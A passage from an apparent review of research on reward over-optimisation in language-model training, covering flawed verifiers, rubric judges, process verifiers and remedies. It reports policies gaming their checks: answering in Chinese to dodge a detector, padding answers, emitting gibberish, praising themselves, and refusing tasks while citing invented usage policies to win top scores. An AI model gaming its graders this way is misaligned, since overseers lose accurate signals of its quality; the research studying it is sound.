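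Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points behind when the check randomly rejected half of its correct answers. A policy can avoid systematic rejections by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, the check rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

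Training plateaued when the check accepted near misses. By about step 50 the check accepted almost every wrong answer, so all four answers to a problem usually got the same reward and the policy had nothing to learn from. The team then accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it. This halved the range of accepted errors, but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

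The two trigger words had very different effects because they came with different behaviour. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then usually did the sum correctly, whereas those rewarded for "python" wrote something like a Python program and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute every answer's training weight as if the trusted check had given the rewards, then average the weights of the answers that contain the trigger. If two answers out of eight are correct, as in the earlier example, each correct answer has a weight of +1.7 and each wrong answer has a weight of −0.6. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of about +0.6, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has one of −0.6.

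They repeated the experiment on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, one run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

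Phrases that tend to accompany correct answers led to a plateau even when rare, because they spread along with those answers. Phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if they were frequent at the start, but rare ones usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without solving anything.

The same check can therefore be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so accepting the word had no effect on it. Policies also did not exploit "python" when it earned a reward only half of the time, since a correct answer always earned one. When it did so 80% of the time, there was a long delay but no complete collapse. The main patterns were the same with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

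The team also tried replacing the flawed check with the trusted one on some steps. Using the trusted check on every tenth step was enough to delay progress where it would otherwise have plateaued. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and the trusted check was needed on every second step to prevent this. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed check accepted everything and only the steps with the trusted check still provided a useful training signal.

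### Why a positive J does not rule out collapse

The "python" check accepts every correct answer, so t = 1 and J = 1 − f, which cannot be negative. For "reason step by", about 84% of OLMo's outputs were wrong at the start and 12.8% of all outputs contained the phrase. At most about 15% of the wrong answers therefore contained it, so J was at least about 0.85. Yet this check led to collapse, while randomly accepting half of the wrong answers (J = 0.5) lowered the score by only six points.

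The equation from Rad and colleagues still holds under its assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. A correct answer then earns more on average than any wrong one. With a trigger, some wrong answers earn the full reward every time, and the policy can learn to write only those. As they replace other wrong answers, f rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0, where the equation predicts that learning stops, which accounts for the plateaus. A collapse also requires the accepted wrong answers to replace correct ones that earn just as much.

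Moya and colleagues work out when this happens for a check that never rejects a correct answer. Let A be the share of answers that the check accepts and q the share of those that are wrong, so that A(1 − q) of all answers are correct. If A rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 38.5%. In their continuous model of training, which follows the exact average gradient, q grows whenever

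(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the parameter changes that would most increase the log-probability of correct, accepted wrong and rejected answers, respectively. The second term is never negative, and for fixed s_G, s_H and s_N it grows with q, so accepted errors can be self-reinforcing. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative enough to outweigh the second term.

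In a small simulated task, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The same team trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update, 95.2% were correct.

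They also prove that no correction based on the check's verdicts alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The verdicts would be the same if the correct and wrong accepted answers were swapped, so an update that helps in one case does harm in the other.

### Flawed checks that nobody corrupted on purpose

Errors designed by researchers may be easier to exploit than those in ordinary software. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with the short test suites of MBPP, which audits had shown to accept wrong programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks, basing the reward on either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 automatically generated ones. The two conditions were otherwise identical. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance.

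After 400 steps, the model trained on the longer suites scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks than the model trained on the original tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The original tests did inflate the training reward by 8.4 points. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the longer suite, but this share did not grow during training. It also did not grow in any of the 12 runs of 800 steps on two other model families, although for one family a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected.

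Only about half of these false positives were wrong programs, and those had little in common. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones.

The experiment had limited ability to detect harm from bad rewards. In the main family, both versions of the model improved by less than three points on held-out MBPP tasks, so there was little progress to lose. Longer training or a stronger model might give different results.

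However, a model can learn a shortcut when the check is naturally incomplete. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and must find the rule behind them, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The check tests only whether the answer gives every example its correct label, so a model can pass by listing each example's label without finding any rule.

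To detect answers that list labels for particular trains instead of stating a rule, a second check runs each answer on a logically isomorphic task, which has the same structure under different names. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels there, but a list does not. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, took this shortcut, and did so more often on complex tasks and with more computation. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral did not.

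These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the team's own training runs are stronger evidence. Rewarding a model with the label check produced the shortcut, and rewarding it with the isomorphic check eliminated the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250.

### Mistakes that many prompts accept

In one of these studies, listing labels works on every task, while in the other, a wrong program that passes one short test suite is usually no use on another. Li and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a tiny network to answer 64 multiplication problems with two-digit strings. The check accepted the right answer and one wrong string for each problem, so its false positive rate stayed constant as they varied how many problems shared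 the same wrong string.

In theory, training should not change the wrong strings' share of accepted answers. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. All accepted answers have r = 1, so their probabilities change by the same factor.

Real training departs from this because one network answers all the problems, so an update for one problem affects the others. Suppose a share u of the problems accept a certain mistake, and the policy's answers pass at an average rate V. Each problem that accepts the mistake pushes its probability up in proportion to 1 − V, and each problem that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to V. If all problems count equally, the net push is

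u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A mistake that the checker accepts on a quarter of the problems therefore becomes less common once more than a quarter of the policy's answers pass. Since the pass rate V rises during training, a mistake can spread early and decline later. Li and colleagues warn that other effects are about as large, and that the outcome depends on which problems the model tends to make the mistake on.

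Before training, wrong strings made up 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted. When the checker accepted a different wrong string for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong string for all 64 problems, the share after training was 16.0%, a difference from the starting value that could be due to chance, and accuracy was 84.0%. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose by 60 percentage points when the problems shared a string but still fell when each had its own. When each problem had a separate copy of the network, sharing the string no longer made a difference.

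Whether a checker's mistakes are scattered or shared across problems affects which ones developers should repair first. One experiment compared two repairs to a check that made both kinds of mistake. The first removed a string that the check wrongly accepted on every problem, and the second removed the same number of scattered errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and at the higher learning rate the gap was 38 points. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it did not reveal the lower accuracy.

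Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some studies find harmless errors and others find runaway ones. The explanation fits the contrast between Zhang's scattered wrong programs and the label lists, but they tested it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, using errors they had planted. Nobody has measured how widely mistakes are shared in the larger studies.

### Predicting the harm before training

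The error rate and J can both mislead, so developers need another measure they can take in advance. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) propose selection error in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. This is the probability that a check scores the worse of two outputs higher, counting ties as half.

One training experiment used a task in which the quality of an explanation can be scored exactly. A small program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model must name the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could compute every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The true score rewards naming the relevant features and leaving out the irrelevant ones.

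A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps with the exact check and with flawed versions of it. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Check | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
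| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Asks only if the named features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Looks only at the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The checks that rarely reversed a ranking did little or no harm, even when their scores were far from the true ones. The check that tests only whether the named features determine the decision led the model to pad its answers, because adding an irrelevant feature never lowers the score. In one case the model named eight features when three determined the decision. That check's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell below its starting value. The check that ignores irrelevant features led to the same padding.

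The last check in the table failed in another way. The model already gave the right decision nearly every time, so on 137 of 150 steps all its answers got the same reward and it learned nothing.

The 15% error rate applies to each of ten features, so about 80% of the explanations contain at least one misread feature. The rate is therefore not comparable with Plesner's.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same selection error, checks that overrated answers did about 2.3 times as much damage as checks that underrated them, after allowing for steps with no learning signal. An overrating check rewards a bad habit that the policy can learn, while an underrating one mostly wastes some of the signal. When they repeated the work with other software and a second model, the direction of this difference held but the size of the damage changed. The damage from the check that tests only whether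 the named features settle the decision was 0.218 in the first set of runs but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further runs, three of which were within the margin of error. Changes to the size of the trained component, the numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the gap.

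## Training against learned verifiers: when the proxy score and the true score part

When a neural network supplies the reward, nobody knows its errors in advance. For mathematics problems, researchers can find them with an answer key. For medical advice or creative writing, they mostly use a stronger language model as the trusted check, and the policy may learn to exploit that model's errors too.

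### Rules first, then a model

*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares rule-based and learned verifiers, on fixed answers and in training. About 99% or more of the answers that its three rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86% of correct mathematics answers, while the two that can parse formulas accepted 92% and 93%. Math-Verify, one of these two, rejected more correct answers when the generator was stronger. The team attributes this to hard problems that only stronger generators can solve.

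The team then built a hybrid in which a language model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. With Math-Verify supplying the rules and an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model re-examining the rejections, the share of correct answers accepted on the DeepScaleR training set rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. For every 1,000 correct answers generated, the hybrid accepts 33 more of them than the rules alone, along with about nine more wrong answers.

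This trade-off improved the results of training. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with rewards from the rules alone, and to 57.3% with rewards from the hybrid. The hybrid run took about a quarter longer, but training longer with the rules alone did not match the hybrid's accuracy.

To improve the hybrid further, the team fine-tuned its language model on about 20,000 verification examples. On answers the rules had rejected, the model's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Some of this gain may come from a better prompt, since only the fine-tuned model also saw the original question. But when a policy was trained against the new hybrid, its reward rose sharply at about step 450, while GPT-4o, grading the same outputs against the reference answers, gave steadily lower scores. The policy had learned to answer with a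 single "{" or long gibberish. A hybrid doesn't protect against such answers, because the rules reject them and the model then judges them all.

The same thing happened on two other training sets, after about 400 and 200 steps. The table gives benchmark accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, so it understates how bad the policies eventually became. The third column is for general-verifier, a small model that other researchers had trained to check answers.

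| Training set | Rules only | Rules, then general-verifier | Rules, then the team's fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

In general science, the policy trained with the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the untrained policy, which scored 36.4%. General-verifier gave the largest benefit in this domain, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model verifier matters much more when answers are harder to check.

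It is unclear why the policy exploited the fine-tuned model but not the original. The team tested both models with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The original model accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, and the fine-tuned model accepted 29.5%. Fine-tuning lowered the acceptance rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy found. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to find the original model's weaknesses, in which case a stronger policy might find them.

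Verifiers that give a verdict without writing anything first were much harder to fool. One of these, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six representative kinds of attack. The team attributes the difference to an answer's ability to steer any text a verifier writes before its verdict. When xVerify-3B-Ia replaced the language model in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for about 550 steps. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition reached 21.7%, slightly above the other DeepScaleR runs, but this was a single run and AIME has only 30 problems.

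### Rubric judges that give credit too easily

In rubric-based training, a judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. The reward came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

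Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts gave credit that most of the panel would have refused. For the strong judge, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive rates are higher.

To track the errors during training, the team defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

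The rate can also rise because real progress slows. Suppose an inconsistent judge wrongly credits 30 new criteria in every interval. If the policy also learns to satisfy 47 criteria in an interval, the rate is 30 out of 77, or 39%. If it later learns only 16 per interval, the rate is 30 out of 46, or 65%. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so wrong credits were accumulating. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions.

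The policies' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also diverged. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained on the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

GPT-5.4 described why a judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and the team grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

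Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the same policy assigned to those responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own reward didn't reveal the decline, because it was still at or near its highest value when training ended.

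### A rubric applied well can still reward worse answers

When the panel of three models used the rubrics to compare medical responses, it preferred the policy trained on the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

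The weighting of the rubrics may explain the divergence. About 90% of the weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depends on whether claims are true or on leaving something out. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding material, with little penalty if some of it is wrong. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is only correlational, because the team did not train a policy on reweighted rubrics.

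This finding also weakens the HealthBench evidence. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that check whether a response contains something, so a policy could improve its score while giving worse advice overall. Nobody asked physicians which responses they preferred, and language models also gave the verdicts made without rubrics. Still, such judges usually favour longer responses, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter originals.

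How a rubric is written also affects the trained policy's performance. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained on rubrics written with access to a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without one.

### How long a policy takes to find a planted bias

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one bias at a time. The reward was a rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, which was either a particular word, a blessing, praise of the response itself or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following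 tasks.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which the reward had diverged from the plain rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They compared the onset step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor response has it, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

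| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular word | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular word | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, features that accompanied good responses spread sooner, as in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. But self-praise eventually took over in this experiment, whereas a rare trigger that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared in theirs. The reward may explain the difference. A correct arithmetic answer already earned the full reward, so adding the trigger could not increase it. In the self-praise experiment, even an excellent response earns more if it also praises itself.

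Once the policy had found a feature, the feature usually spread quickly, rising in frequency by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. When the team prompted Qwen3-4B to use that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Exploitation did not occur in two settings, blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, and the team thinks the feature was too rare in each for the policy to discover in time.

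The damage also varied. Training on the plain rubric score raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. With the bonuses for blessings and for a particular word, it rose slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4 respectively, so a policy can exploit its judge and still score higher than it did before training.

### Reasoning judges and the outputs that fool them

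Judges that reason before giving a score do better on static benchmarks, so they might also give better rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with a design like Gao and colleagues'. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores, either directly or after reasoning. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores and had the gold judge grade the results.

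The judges without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies ended with the highest possible score from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL divergence penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then quickly. The team found the reason by reading the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy after 1,100 steps. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits that lead to success, the model declined and cited a platform rule against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note stating that the refusal was correct, and an invented usage policy that banned exactly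 this request. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

All 100 outputs the team inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of responses for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. In creative writing, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than Gemini 2.5 did. On hard prompts it won only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3. That policy's outputs included invented user requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard.

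The small judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies trained on it still collapsed.

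The result depended on a training stage before reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning. Without this stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well (85.1), but policies trained against it collapsed like the others. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also inherits its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge can fool the gold judge too. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which had no part in training, also overrated similar outputs.

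A difference in tasks may explain why these results differ from those of the mathematics experiments, in which the robust verifier, xVerify, was the one that did not reason. xVerify had a reference answer and only had to decide whether two answers matched. The judges here had nothing to compare a response with, so a response could also mislead them about what the task required.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

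The results from Liu and colleagues affect every experiment that uses a model's score as the true score. Let Q be a response's real quality. Suppose the training judge's score is Q + S + P and the gold judge's is Q + S + G, where S is the error they share and P and G are their separate errors. The gap between the two scores is P − G, so the shared error cancels. If P and G average zero, and training lowers Q from 5 to 1 but raises S from 0 to 8, both average scores rise from 5 to 9 and the average gap stays at zero.

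A gold score that falls while the training score rises is therefore fairly good evidence of over-optimisation, although the gold judge might just be scoring unusual text too low. A rising gold score is much weaker evidence of improvement. This doubt applies less to the earlier experiments in which the gold score fell.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends the usual design, in which a stronger judge from another model family re-grades the policy every 20 steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a divergence between the two judges' score curves. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every response, but here the bias changes during training because the policy is learning to write responses that increase it.

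Using several gold judges from different companies reduces the problem, but they may still share errors, as Kohli found with nine judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate counts a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it, so it misses a wrong credit that even one member accepts. Their strong training judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that gave the fake refusals top marks. The flat exploitation rate with this judge may partly mean that the policy had not yet found such a trick, though a refusal would probably fail most criteria in a detailed rubric.

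An answer key does not have this weakness. GPT-4o's grades in *From Accuracy to Robustness* are also relatively safe, because GPT-4o only compared answers with a reference and the benchmark results confirmed its verdicts. Its labels also closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers.

### Process verifiers as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a process verifier as the only reward, and measured accuracy against an answer key. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

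In the Qwen run, the policy's entire output was a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This happened because the Qwen verifier checks each step for errors, and the reward was the lowest step score. Adding a step can lower this minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution is one harmless sentence. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, would create the same incentive in training.

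The reward was the Skywork verifier's estimate of the chance of success, taken at the last step. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. To measure how much of the reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's rephrased solutions. Wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can hardly reflect better answers when accuracy was this low.

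Rephrasing might lower any solution's reward, which would inflate the 43%. But in a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered a larger Skywork verifier's scores by only 0.02 on average. In the same test, removing the question lowered that verifier's scores by 0.20 and the Qwen verifier's by just 0.07, so much of what these verifiers reward apparently does not depend on the problem.

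Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork verifier's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions that the search had not used. No string had much effect on the Qwen verifier. Yet the policy got a perfect reward from the Qwen verifier in under 100 steps, so a verifier that resists this kind of attack can still fail in training.

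These are extreme cases, partly because the policy was so weak. It solved almost no AIME problems before training, so it had little accuracy to lose and few correct solutions to reinforce. Even training against an exact check might have improved it very little. The experiment shows that a process verifier's reward can approach its maximum without the policy improving. It doesn't show what would happen to a policy that can already solve many of the problems.

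### Small policies and few runs

Most of the policies in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and training is expensive enough that researchers often run each setting only once. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, so their error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

The large failures are much more certain than the exact onset steps or differences of two or three points between verifiers. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three policies on each of four sizes of non-reasoning judge, and all of them collapsed. The team's fine-tuned verifier in the mathematics experiments failed on all three training sets. The hybrid's 2.3-point advantage over the rules comes from comparing the best checkpoints of one run each, although the hybrids with general-verifier had a similar advantage on the other datasets.

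In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same rubrics with five different judges, and repeated part of the work with five random seeds. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, average accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge. The test half has only about 100 questions, so the range is about six questions. On HealthBench, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether the model was trained at all. The GPQA results are more trustworthy because GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench responses and was also one of the five training judges.

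In the same study, the apparent damage from training depended on the response length limit used in the evaluation. On a smaller HealthBench test with a limit of about 4,000 characters, the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, well below the untrained model's 0.266. In that test, 97% of the trained policy's responses reached the limit, compared with 4% of the untrained model's. With a much higher limit, the trained policy scored above the untrained model.

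Whether a run shows exploitation depends on how long it lasts. Liu, Yu and colleagues would have missed the fake refusals if they had stopped at step 500, and the run in which xVerify held up lasted about 550 steps. Larger policies could find weaknesses sooner because they can produce a wider range of outputs, or they could need them less because they do the task well enough without them. The only direct evidence here comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

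## Trials of remedies: what has been shown to delay or prevent over-optimisation

Over-optimisation requires errors in the check and enough search to find them, so a remedy can target either. Developers can search less, use a trusted check more often, repair the check in use, or change how training uses its results. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error, and a remedy that handles random errors well may not help with errors the policy can exploit.

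### Searching less, or trusting the top score less

Stopping early is the oldest remedy. Cobbe and colleagues stopped well short of the peak in most of their 2021 experiments. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N in 2022 implies that the exact number of samples hardly matters. If the true score peaks at 100 samples, anything from 6 to about 9,000 keeps at least three-quarters of the greatest gain. (On that curve, when the square root of the KL divergence is x times its value at the peak, the gain is x(2 − x) times its maximum.) Rare errors that outscore everything else leave less room. In the earlier example where 0.1% of outputs are such errors, accuracy peaks at 24 samples.

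Developers need some true scores to find the stopping point. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called hedging, which uses outputs with known true scores to choose the number of draws or a similar setting. In their 2025 tests, it reduced reward hacking on mathematics, reasoning and human-preference tasks.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in training worked much like early stopping. The policy settled sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. In the 2026 experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies trained against judges without reasoning collapsed with or without a KL penalty.

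Other methods keep the number of draws but rely less on the single highest score. In the example with 0.1% bad outputs, suppose all correct outputs give the same answer and the top three outputs vote. The vote fails only if at least two of the three are bad, so accuracy at 1,000 draws rises from 37% to 74%. At 10,000 draws, about ten outputs are bad and the vote nearly always fails. Letting the top 10% of draws vote avoids this, because only about 1% of the voters are bad regardless of the number of draws.

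Huang, Block and colleagues modify best-of-N by choosing an output at random rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. An output's chance of selection rises with its score above a threshold. This limits how much more likely any single output can become than under the model's own sampling, and they prove that their guarantee does not weaken as more outputs are drawn. Backtracking similarly lets guided search recover from a scorer's mistake.

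A pessimistic ensemble scores each output with several networks and uses the lowest score, so a bad output scores high only if every network overrates it. If a tenth of the bad outputs that one network overrates are also overrated by all the others, the 0.1% in the example becomes 0.01%. Accuracy at 1,000 draws then rises from 37% to 90%, but by 10,000 draws it is back at 37%. The ensemble also underrates every correct output that any one network underrates.

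How much an ensemble helps depends on how many errors its members share. Gupta and Joshi report that one method that accounts for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In Kohli's tests of nine judges, however, smarter ways of combining verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose members err independently. Neither study used the combined verdicts as a training reward.

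### Refitting the scorer on executed results

A developer can keep a learned scorer up to date with a changing policy by running a trusted check on some of the policy's new outputs and refitting the scorer to the results. Refitting also changes the reward on the steps between trusted checks, which simply alternating between the scorer and a trusted check does not do.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested refitting a reward model during training in September 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on MBPP's Python tasks, with rewards from a linear model that scores a program by its surface and syntax features. They first fitted the linear model to 1,600 executed programs from the untrained policy. They left it unchanged in one run and refitted it every 25 steps in two others, using fresh labels for 10% of the policy's recent programs. The labels came from running the tests in one of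 these two runs and from a language-model judge in the other. A fourth run used test results directly as the reward.

| Reward | Final proxy score | Final true score | Best true score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Scorer refitted on judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Scorer refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

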